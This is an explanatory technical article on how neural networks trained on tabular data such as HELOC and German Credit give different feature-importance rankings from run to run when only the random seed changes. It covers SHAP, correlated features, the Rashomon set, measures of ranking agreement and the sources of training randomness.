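# Why feature-importance rankings of neural networks on tabular data change with the random seed, and the role of correlated features

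## Feature-importance rankings and repeated training

A feature-importance ranking orders a model's inputs by how much its predictions depend on them. A lender may use the ranking to tell applicants what counted against them, an auditor may check it for a column that should have no influence, and a biologist may use it to choose which measurements to follow up. The ranking usually comes from a single trained model. But a neural network's weights start at random values, so training again on the same data with a different seed produces a different network, which can predict just as well and have a different ranking.

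Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained a small network 1,000 times on the HELOC data, a public table on home equity lines of credit with 23 features per borrower. They changed only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, and the resulting networks performed about equally well. They then compared the five most influential features for individual borrowers across networks. Under SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, an average of 3.75 of the five matched in both identity and direction, and all five matched in 18% of comparisons. If a lender retrained with a new seed, a borrower would most likely get a different list of five reasons, even though the new network performed about as well as the old one.

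Tabular data of this sort have a row for each case, a column for each feature and a column for the outcome. Categories must first be converted into numbers. One-hot encoding does this by turning a category such as type of housing into several columns of zeros and ones. After this step, the German Credit data, another public table of loan applicants, have 70 features in the same experiments.

The network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the most basic kind of neural network. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Ley and colleagues used hidden layers of 128, 64 and 16 units. With 23 inputs and two outputs, the network has 12,402 weights and constants. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training rows.

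Two runs are "otherwise identical" if they share the same rows, split between training and test data, encoding, layer sizes, length of training and settings such as the learning rate. The seed then controls slightly different things in different experiments. Ley and colleagues did not shuffle the data between passes and used no dropout (the random switching-off of units), so only the starting weights differed. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, also used the seed to set the order of the training data. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, drew a new training set for each run. That is a different experiment because the training data change, although its results are also called stability.

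### Importance for one row

An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. The cheapest is the input gradient, or saliency,

$$g_k(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_k},$$

the slope of the network's output $f$ as feature $k$ moves slightly away from its value in row $x$. A single backward pass through the network, the operation that training itself relies on, gives the slopes for all features at once. Sorting features by $|g_k|$ makes sense only if they share a scale, since a slope per dollar and a slope per year are not comparable. Researchers therefore standardise the columns first.

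SHAP looks further than the immediate neighbourhood of the row. Let $M$ be the number of features and $S$ a set of features that leaves out $k$. Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep this row's values and all the others take values from a collection of reference rows. The Shapley value of feature $k$ is

$$\phi_k(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

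The weights give every order of revealing the features equal influence. Suppose there are only two features and the average predicted risk of default is 0.20. Revealing an applicant's missed payments raises it to 0.50, revealing their income raises it to 0.40, and revealing both raises it to 0.60. Missed payments add 0.30 when revealed first and 0.20 when revealed second, so they get the average, 0.25. Income adds 0.20 when revealed first and 0.10 when revealed second, so it gets 0.15. Together they account for the 0.40 by which this applicant's predicted risk exceeds the average.

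Exact computation needs $2^{M-1}$ sets for each feature, about 4.2 million with HELOC's 23, so in practice software samples them. KernelSHAP estimates all the Shapley values for a row together as the coefficients of a regression. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) describe it alongside simpler samplers in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. KernelSHAP is still slow. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 rows with 1,024 sets and 100 reference rows.

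Sampling also adds randomness unrelated to training. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, two SHAP runs on the same trained network and the same German Credit applicant shared none of their top three features. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by using the same samples for every network, so two networks with identical predictions everywhere would also have identical attributions.

### Importance for a whole model

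Global importance is one number per feature for the entire model. With SHAP, the usual choice is the mean absolute attribution over $n$ rows,

$$I_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_k(x_i)|,$$

where the absolute value stops a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others from cancelling itself out. The computation costs as much as explaining $n$ single rows.

Permutation importance does without attributions for single rows. It is the rise in average error $L$ after shuffling one column:

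$$P_k = L\bigl(f; X^{(k)}, y\bigr) - L(f; X, y),$$

with $X$ the table, $y$ the true outcomes and $X^{(k)}$ the table with column $k$ shuffled. This takes one extra round of predictions per feature and shuffle, with no retraining. The two measures can part ways. Mean absolute SHAP registers any effect on predictions, while permutation importance registers only effects on error, so a network that has latched on to a useless column may give that column a sizeable SHAP value and a permutation importance near zero on fresh data. Both fill in values from other rows, which breaks a feature's ties to the features it correlates with.

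Retraining can change a network's global feature ranking as well as its attributions for single rows. The HELOC figures don't show whether the global ranking changes, because they concern single borrowers and differences on single rows can average out. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features across retrained models. For the baseline MLP, the top-five sets from two runs had an average Jaccard index (features in both sets divided by features in either) of 0.38, which corresponds to between two and three shared features.

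### Correlation and the variance inflation factor

The correlation $r$ between two features is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Multicollinearity is broader: a linear combination of the other features predicts this one well. To measure it, regress feature $k$ on all the others, take the share of variance explained, $R_k^2$, and compute the variance inflation factor

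$$\mathrm{VIF}_k = \frac{1}{1 - R_k^2}.$$

The name comes from linear regression, where correlation with the other features multiplies the variance of a feature's estimated coefficient by this factor. With only two features, $R_k^2 = r^2$, so $\mathrm{VIF} = 1/(1-r^2)$.

| $r$ | VIF | Multiplier on the coefficient's standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.98 | 25.3 | 5.03 |

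The variance inflation factor (VIF) rises most steeply as the correlation between two features approaches 1. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a typical correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 between income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data, which on its own implies a VIF between 2.0 and 3.6. The correlation between the perimeter and area of tumour cell nuclei in the Wisconsin breast cancer data reaches 0.98.

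A table of pairwise correlations can miss multicollinearity. For example, when a categorical feature with four equally common values is one-hot encoded, any two of the resulting columns have a correlation of only −1/3. Yet the four columns always add up to 1, so each is an exact linear function of the other three and has an infinite variance inflation factor (VIF).

The variance inflation factor (VIF) can be computed from the data alone, without training a network. Its derivation assumes a linear model, so it doesn't automatically apply to feature importance in an MLP.

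### The Rashomon set

Correlation matters to repeated training because it widens the range of models that fit the data. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in some class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model $f^*$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

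For linear models, the set of models with error within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an explicit formula. Brunet and colleagues derive it for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), where the set is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients. With standardised features and no penalty, it follows that the coefficient $\theta_k$ can lie anywhere in an interval of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{VIF}_k}$, where $\mathrm{VIF}_k$ is the variance inflation factor of feature $k$. For two features with correlation $r = 0.98$, the interval is about five times as wide as for uncorrelated features. The Shapley value in this setting is $\theta_k x_k$, so if the interval includes zero, two models with nearly equal error can give the same feature contributions of opposite sign.

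*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proved that for any two-class classifier there is another that assigns the same label at every point but has almost arbitrary input gradients outside a thin zone around the decision boundary. The construction takes any bounded, reasonably smooth function, divides the input space into regions by label, and adds a constant in each region to put the function on the correct side of zero, which doesn't change its gradients. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a classifier. The networks trained in the paper are better evidence, because on German Credit, networks of similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their top five features by input gradient.

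The Rashomon set contains every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and retraining with new seeds may reach only a small part of it. Ordinary least squares, for example, returns the same coefficients every time if there is no exact collinearity, however wide the ellipsoid of near-optimal coefficients. Brunet and colleagues compared variation across model choices with variation across seeds on a table of credit-card customers. Among the 36 best of 1,224 models that differed in type, settings and seed, the top three features for a customer differed between two models, in identity or sign, 79% of the time. Among 100 networks that differed only in the seed, the figure was 51%.

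### What a ranking is meant to describe

People use the same feature-importance computation to answer two different questions. A lender explaining a refusal wants to know which features its particular network uses, because that network made the prediction. A biologist choosing what to measure wants to know which features matter in the data, or which ones networks of this kind use when trained on it.

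A ranking that changes with the seed may still be correct for the lender's purpose. If one network relies mainly on last month's repayment and another on the month before, two different rankings describe them correctly. Brunet and colleagues note that explanations faithful to a model should change when the model changes. The drawback is that an explanation holds only until the lender retrains the network.

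The biologist has a harder problem. The data did not change between the runs, so two conflicting orders cannot both be right about them. Let $\hat I_k(s)$ be the importance of feature $k$ from the run with seed $s$, and $I_k$ the quantity the biologist is after. On a fixed table, the mean squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[(\hat I_k(s) - I_k)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat I_k(s)] - I_k\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_s\bigl(\hat I_k(s)\bigr).$$

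All of the variance over seeds counts as error. If we define $I_k$ as the average over all runs on this table, the first term vanishes and seed variance is the only error. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) also treats importance as something to estimate, and measures the error on benchmark functions such as Friedman 1, in which five inputs affect the outcome and any others are noise. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several near-optimal models exist, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process behind the data.

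Agreement between seeds does not answer the biologist's question either, since the first term can be large while the second is small. Good accuracy also does not guarantee a stable ranking. Gan and colleagues, who varied the training data and not the seed, found no association between prediction accuracy and the stability of interpretations.

Caraker and colleagues formalize the conflict between the two purposes as a theorem. If two equally good models put features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders, a method that ranks every pair of features and gives the same ranking for both models must misdescribe one of them. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. The proof requires only that such a pair of models exists, which the paper derives for correlated features with symmetric roles in the data.

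### Early work on network weights

Researchers ran into the problem long before SHAP. In 1991 G. D. Garson proposed calculating importance directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer. His method divides each hidden unit's influence on the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their weights into that unit.

Ecologists adopted this approach, and in 2002 Julian Olden and Donald Jackson added a randomisation test. They shuffled the outcome column, retrained the network, and repeated this many times to learn how large an input's contribution can be by chance. Every retraining began from the original network's starting weights, so differences in starting weights did not affect the comparison, but the test also could not measure their effect.

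Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared methods on simulated data with a known importance ranking. The best method multiplied the weights along each path from an input to the output and summed the products, $\sum_h w_{kh} v_h$, where $w_{kh}$ links input $k$ to hidden unit $h$ and $v_h$ links that unit to the output. This method keeps the signs of the weights, which Garson's method discards. It recovered the whole ranking, while the other methods recovered at most the first few places.

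Ten years later the transport engineers Juan de Oña and Concepción Garrido focused a paper on this instability. Using a survey of public transport passengers in Granada, they observed that importance changed with the method, the network's architecture and the initial random weights, and they proposed computing it from a set of networks instead of one.

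## Measuring agreement between two rankings

De Oña and Garrido found that feature importance changed with the initial weights, but how much two rankings differ depends on the measure of agreement. In the freight-mode study, two such measures ranked the models' stability in opposite orders. To see why this can happen, suppose one run ranks six features A B C D E F and another ranks them B A C D F E.

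### Agreement over the whole list

Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. With $P$ features and $d_k$ the difference between feature $k$'s two ranks, it equals

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{P(P^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho_S$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the example, A, B, E and F each move one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 4 and $\rho_S = 1 - 24/210 = 0.886$. Because the differences are squared, one feature that moves ten places counts as much as a hundred features that move one place each.

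Kendall's tau counts pairs. If the two runs agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{P(P-1)/2}.$$

Six features make 15 pairs, and the two runs order A–B and E–F differently, so $\tau = (13-2)/15 = 0.733$. The share of pairs ordered differently is $(1-\tau)/2$, here 2 in 15. Tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's coefficient for the same lists, so a tau of 0.73 in one paper doesn't mean less agreement than a Spearman of 0.89 in another.

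Neither coefficient depends on where in the list a swap happens. Spearman would be 0.943 if only A and B had changed places, or if only E and F had. But only the first swap matters to a lender who reports the top reason for a refusal.

For more than two runs, a common summary is Kendall's $W$. Let $R_k$ be the sum of feature $k$'s ranks over $m$ runs and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_k (R_k-\bar R)^2}{m^2(P^3-P)}.$$

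The rank sums in the example are 3, 3, 6, 8, 11 and 11, which gives $W = 0.943$. This exceeds the two lists' Spearman coefficient because $W$ is the average Spearman coefficient over all $m^2$ pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. If $\bar\rho_S$ is the average over pairs of different runs, $W = (1 + (m-1)\bar\rho_S)/m$. Unrelated rankings therefore have an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.2 for five. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, prove that $\bar\rho_S$ averages 0 for random rankings with any number of features, so it is easier to compare across studies than $W$.

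They also prove that

$$\bar\rho_S = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of a feature's rank over runs}}{(P^2-1)/12},$$

and this formula can turn a coefficient back into places. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained XGBoost, a tree ensemble and not a neural network, with 100 seeds on a table of credit-card customers with 79 columns. For the global SHAP rankings $W$ was 0.9775, which sounds close to perfect. With 79 features the denominator is 520, so the average rank variance was about 11.7 and the typical standard deviation 3.4 places. One column ranged from 15th to 61st.

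### Agreement at the top

Readers of a ranking often look only at the first few features. Top-$k$ overlap compares the sets $A_k$ and $B_k$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features in two runs, either as the fraction $|A_k \cap B_k|/k$ or as the Jaccard index $|A_k \cap B_k|/|A_k \cup B_k|$. A fraction $f$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $f/(2-f)$. In the example, the top-five sets share four features, so the fraction is 0.8 and the Jaccard index is 0.67. The top-three sets are identical, so both measures equal 1, even though the two runs rank different features first.

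Some overlap occurs by chance. If two rankings of $P$ features are unrelated, each feature in the first top-$k$ set has probability $k/P$ of being in the second, so the expected fraction shared is $k/P$. For the top five of 30 features this is 0.17, and the expected Jaccard index is 0.10. The same overlap is further above chance when a table has more features. Sharing two of the top five is 1.8 times the chance level with HELOC's 23 features and 5.6 times with the 70 columns of the encoded German Credit data.

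Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects the overlap for chance. The index is

$$\frac{f - k/P}{1 - k/P},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 on average for random ones. Two of five shared features score 0.23 with 23 features and 0.35 with 70.

Average overlap also takes account of the order within the top $k$. If $f_d$ is the overlap fraction of the two top-$d$ sets, average overlap is the mean of these fractions from the first place down to the $k$-th:

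$$\mathrm{AO}@k = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_k}{k}.$$

The example has overlaps of 0, 1 and 1 at the first three depths, so $\mathrm{AO}@3 = 0.67$. First place counts at every depth and third place only at the last, so a change in the top feature lowers the score a lot. For unrelated rankings, the expected value is $(k+1)/(2P)$, or 0.10 for the top five of 30 features. Gan and colleagues used average overlap, the Jaccard index and a top-$k$ version of Kendall's measure on tabular data.

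Rank-biased overlap has no sharp cut-off at $k$. Its weights shrink by a constant factor $\beta$, the persistence, with each further depth:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\beta^d f_d.$$

A small persistence puts nearly all the weight on the first places. If we count agreement as complete beyond the sixth place, the example has an RBO of 0.89 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.49 with $\beta = 0.5$. An RBO value therefore means little unless the persistence is reported with it.

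Tied features need care with all of these measures. Several features may have an importance of exactly zero, and sorting software often leaves them in column order. They then appear in the same order in both runs, which inflates the agreement. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found this inflation in search results when ties were broken by document number. One remedy is to average the agreement over all ways of breaking the ties. Another is to correct for the information that ties remove, as Kendall's tau-b does. The paper recommends the correction when neither list is a reference for the other, as with two training runs.

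### The effect of a long tail

Many tabular datasets have a few strong features and many negligible ones. Suppose 5 of 30 features matter. In one case, two runs rank those five in opposite orders and agree on the order of the other 25. In another, the runs agree on the order of the top five and rank the other 25 at random.

| | Spearman | Kendall | Top-5 overlap | Average overlap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
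| Leaders in opposite order, same tail | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Same leaders, random tail (expected values) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |

The two full-list coefficients are near 1 when the runs disagree completely about the order of the leaders, and low when they agree completely about it. Of the 435 pairs among 30 features, 300 are within the tail and only 10 are among the five leaders. The other 125 pair a leader with a tail feature, and any competent network orders nearly all of these the same way.

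The tail of a ranking can also be highly reproducible. In Lin and Wang's tree ensembles, the same column ranked last in all 100 runs. It indicated an eight-month payment delay in one month, which only 2 of the 30,000 customers had. Columns like this raise $W$ but don't help a lender decide which reasons to give.

### One pair of features

Sometimes the question is only whether one feature outranks another, for example whether income comes before debt-to-income ratio. The misordering probability $p$ is the chance that a single run puts the pair in the opposite order from their average order over many runs. Two independent runs disagree if exactly one of them has the pair the wrong way round. Without ties, this has probability

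$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is the flip rate.

| Misordering probability $p$ | Flip rate $2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

Papers use "flip rate" for both quantities. Caraker and colleagues use it in a theorem on boosted trees for the chance that two independent models disagree on the order of a pair of features. In the same paper's analysis of averaged importances, it is the chance that one averaged ranking has the pair in the wrong order. The two quantities are both 0.5 when the features have equal average importance, but for a pair that seldom changes order, the chance of disagreement is almost twice the chance of a wrong order.

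Flip rates measured on a few runs can exceed 0.5. If ten runs split five against five on which of two features ranks higher, 25 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, a rate of 0.56. The average flip rate over all pairs of features is $(1-\bar\tau)/2$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average Kendall coefficient between runs, so tau summarizes across all pairs of features the disagreement that the flip rate measures for each pair.

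The way ties are handled can change a flip rate far more than the choice of definition. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised model of boosted trees, one feature in a group of $g$ correlated features dominates and the others tie exactly. If ties don't count as disagreement, two independent models put a given pair of features from the group in opposite orders with probability $2/g^2$, which is 0.08 for a group of five. If ties are broken at random, the probability is 0.5 for any group size.

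### Variation in the scores

Some studies measure how much the importance score itself varies. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's importance over runs divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_s(\hat I_k(s))}{\mathrm{mean}_s(\hat I_k(s))}.$$

The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, has no units, so it can be used to compare importance measures with different scales. But dividing by the mean can make weak features look too unstable. Suppose a leading feature has a mean importance of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a weak one has a mean of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their coefficients are 0.10 and 0.50. The weak feature looks five times less stable, although its score varies only a twentieth as much and may never affect the ranks that readers look at. The problem is worse with permutation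 importance, because a useless feature's mean can be close to zero or negative.

A low coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee a stable rank either. Suppose a second feature's score has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so that its coefficient and the leading feature's are both about 0.10. If the scores vary independently and are normally distributed, the two features swap places in 46% of pairs of runs.

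Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, avoid the division by using ranks. Their instability index is the square root of the average rank variance among the top $k$ features, so it is measured in rank positions. They tested it on random forests, changing the seed for the importance calculation but not for training. On a synthetic table with 40 features, 20 of them pure noise, LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, was more stable than SHAP for the top features, but SHAP was more stable once $k$ included most of the list. The choice of $k$ can therefore determine which method appears more stable, as one would expect with so many noise features at the bottom of the ranking.

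### Credit for correlated substitutes

All the measures so far compare features by name. If one run has the perimeter of cell nuclei in its top two and another has the area, these measures count a disagreement, although the two columns have a correlation of 0.98. Researchers in feature selection, where an algorithm picks a subset of columns, have developed measures that give credit for such substitutions. They designed them mostly for small changes in the data, but the calculations need only a set of features from each run, so they work equally well for top-$k$ sets from different seeds.

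The starting point is a measure that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown published in 2018. For each feature, record a 1 in every run that selects it and a 0 in every other run, and let $s_f^2$ be the sample variance of these values for feature $f$. With $\bar k$ the average number of selected features,

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\sum_f s_f^2}{\bar k\,(1-\bar k/P)}.$$

$\hat\Phi$ is 1 if every run selects the same set and 0 on average if the runs select at random. With six features, four runs might select {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Each of the first four features appears in half the runs and has a variance of 1/3. The numerator and denominator are both 4/3, so $\hat\Phi = 0$, the average for random selection. But if features 1 and 2 are near copies, and so are 3 and 4, every run has selected essentially the same information.

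Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, also count how the selections of similar features vary together:

$$\hat\Phi_{\mathbb{C}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{f,g} c_{fg}\,s_{fg}}{\sum_{f,g} c_{fg}\,s^0_{fg}}.$$

$c_{fg}$ is the similarity of features $f$ and $g$, $s_{fg}$ is the covariance of their zeros and ones over runs, and $s^0_{fg}$ is the same covariance under random selection. The sums include each feature paired with itself, where the similarity is 1 and the covariance is the feature's variance. Feature 1 appears exactly when feature 2 doesn't, so their covariance is −1/3. With a similarity of 1 within each pair, these negative covariances cancel the variances, and the score rises from 0 to 1. With a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.89.

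Adjusting a stability measure for related features can change which method looks more stable. Sechidis and colleagues selected biomarkers from a lung-cancer trial with 1,217 patients, leaving out a random 5% of the data in each of 50 runs. Boosted trees were more stable than an information-based selection method under the unadjusted measure. When they treated related biomarkers, such as three measures of liver function, as interchangeable, the information-based method was clearly more stable, because its selections had mostly switched between related biomarkers.

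How much credit to give for swapping one correlated feature for another is a judgement. In tests on ten public datasets, Sechidis and colleagues counted two features as fully interchangeable if their absolute Spearman correlation exceeded 0.5. That is generous, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variance in one feature's ranks unexplained by the other's. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) recommends treating features as exchangeable only if they are highly similar. Such credit often makes sense for a biologist choosing what to measure. A lender can't use it so freely, because an applicant who reads "income" in one letter and "debt-to-income ratio" in the next has received two different reasons.

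Hamer and Dupont, in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, found that the adjusted score has no lower limit. Suppose two runs each select four equally important pieces of information and have two in common. For one of the shared pieces, the first run uses a single column, while the second spreads the same importance over ten perfect copies of that column. Half the information agrees, but in a table with many features the adjusted score is −4.

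Their alternative uses importance scores. It matches importance from one run with importance from the other, weights each matched amount by the similarity of the two features, and chooses the matching with the highest total. Suppose one run gives 0.6 of the importance to perimeter and 0.4 to texture, and another gives 0.1 to perimeter, 0.5 to area and 0.4 to texture. Matching by name alone gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Perimeter and area have a similarity of 0.98, so matching the remaining 0.5 of perimeter with area adds 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 and brings the score to 0.99. The score always lies between 0 and 1, and its advantage for neural networks is that it uses all the importances, with no cut-off at $k$.

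Pairwise similarity still misses multicollinearity among several columns. If two runs select different sets of three from the four one-hot columns of a categorical feature, the sets contain exactly the same information, but a measure based on pairwise correlations raises their agreement score only slightly because those correlations are weak. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) instead compares the subspaces that the selected columns span, meaning all the linear combinations of those columns. After centring, any three of the four one-hot columns span the same subspace.

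## What a random seed changes in training, and how to isolate its effect

An agreement score measures how much two rankings differ but doesn't show why. The two runs may have started from different weights, trained on different rows, computed explanations for different rows, or drawn different random samples to estimate the same Shapley values. To attribute the difference to the seed, an experimenter has to hold everything else fixed, and not every published experiment does.

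### Where training uses random numbers

A random seed determines the sequence of numbers that a pseudorandom number generator produces, and training uses this sequence to set the network's starting weights. Software usually draws each weight from a distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on the number of inputs to the layer. With the common choice of a variance of $2/n$ for $n$ inputs, the first-layer weights of a network for HELOC's 23 features have a standard deviation of 0.29. The starting weights have to differ between units because, if all units in a hidden layer had the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same updates and stay identical.

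Training then repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the list of all weights after $t$ updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a small batch of rows. The seed decides which rows share a batch and in what order the batches come. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained MLPs on 3,600 rows of a table called Waveform. With batches of 32, one pass through the data takes about 113 updates and the full 100 passes about 11,300. A different order changes the gradient at nearly every one of them. These networks also used dropout, so each update switched off a random half of the hidden units.

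In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the seed of an MLP sets the starting weights and the batch order. If training stops early based on a validation set, the seed also determines which rows go into that set. Some scripts pass the same seed to the function that splits the table into training and test rows. So when a paper reports changing "only the seed", the training data may have changed too.

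Graphics processors add randomness that no seed controls. They sum many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested cuDNN, the library that runs many neural-network operations on Nvidia processors. In one test, a single operation's output varied by 0.003% between repetitions. Users can switch this behaviour off, but doing so made the operations about 15% slower.

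### How a small difference grows

A rounding error of that size can still lead to a different network. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the weights of two runs after $t$ updates. If the runs use the same batches and the difference is small,

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each update multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. A convex loss has no negative curvature, so with a small enough learning rate the difference never grows. The loss of a network with a hidden layer is not convex. Where $\lambda$ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the difference grows exponentially. At 1% per update, a difference of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would reach 1 after about 2,150 updates, less than a fifth of the Waveform training.

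A simple example has a single weight and the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which is zero at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ and has a hump between them. A run that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, and a run that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. A tiny difference in the starting weight therefore determines which of two equally good solutions the run reaches.

Summers and Dinneen measured this growth in a 14-layer network that classifies small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. They trained it twice, changing only one weight between runs, by the smallest amount its 32-bit format allows. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

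A linear model under the same treatment gave the same predictions on every test image. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points. This result is more relevant to tabular data, where MLPs often have only one to three hidden layers. The size of the effect depends on the task. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, two networks that began one bit apart disagreed on 0.30% of test images, compared with 0.56% when all random choices varied. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result on CIFAR-10 and found that it depends on the length of training.

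Networks with different weights can still produce the same ranking. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units changes the order of its weights but not its predictions or attributions. The runs' predictions differed on some test images, so the runs had learned different functions, not just renumbered copies of the same network.

*Agree to Disagree*, by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, compares explanations directly, also on images. It trains a simple classifier to identify which of two networks produced a given list of SHAP values. The consistency score is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. The score averaged about 33% for neural networks and 94% for support vector machines, whose training problem is convex. This contrast fits the account above, but the measure is very sensitive. A small, consistent difference in the SHAP values of a few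 pixels would let the classifier tell two networks apart even if both ranked the pixels in almost the same order.

### Whether the solutions are equally good

Networks trained from different seeds usually differ in test accuracy, but this can be a poor reason to prefer one network's feature ranking over another's. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each on two halves of the test set to see whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points on the full test set, but the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. After full training, the networks made nearly independent errors on individual images and had almost the same accuracy on new data, so a ranking from the best-scoring seed would have come from an ordinary network.

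This doesn't always carry over to tabular data. ISOLET is a table of 617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters. In Apicella and colleagues' experiment, networks with different starting weights had an average accuracy of about 86% on it, with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points. If their errors on the roughly 1,560 test rows had been independent, the standard deviation could not have exceeded

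$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1560}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. So some of these networks really were better than others. Jordan saw the same pattern in networks that had trained only briefly, and the ISOLET networks may also have stopped short of convergence. An experiment on equally good networks should therefore check their accuracies first. Apicella and colleagues did so by comparing attributions only among networks within a chosen distance of the best, at most three points.

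### Whether the source of randomness matters

If any small difference between training runs grows until the runs are unrelated, it should hardly matter which random choice caused it. Summers and Dinneen found this to be true on CIFAR-10, using 100 networks for each row of this table.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
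| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| cuDNN operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All sources except the one-bit change | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The networks' final accuracies varied nearly as much when the random choices differed only after the first 50 of 500 training passes as when they differed from the start.

Other researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. In Jordan's summary of the literature, two studies found that starting weights matter more than data order, and one found the reverse. All of this work measured predictions or accuracy, not attributions.

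For each tabular dataset they studied, Apicella and colleagues trained four pools of 100 MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 units. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the batch order, in another only dropout, and in the last all three. They took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for a row and compared the features with the highest attributions. Varying only the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap in top features, about as low as varying all three. Varying only the batch order or dropout gave more overlap. The pattern held for input gradients and three other attribution methods. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed much less.

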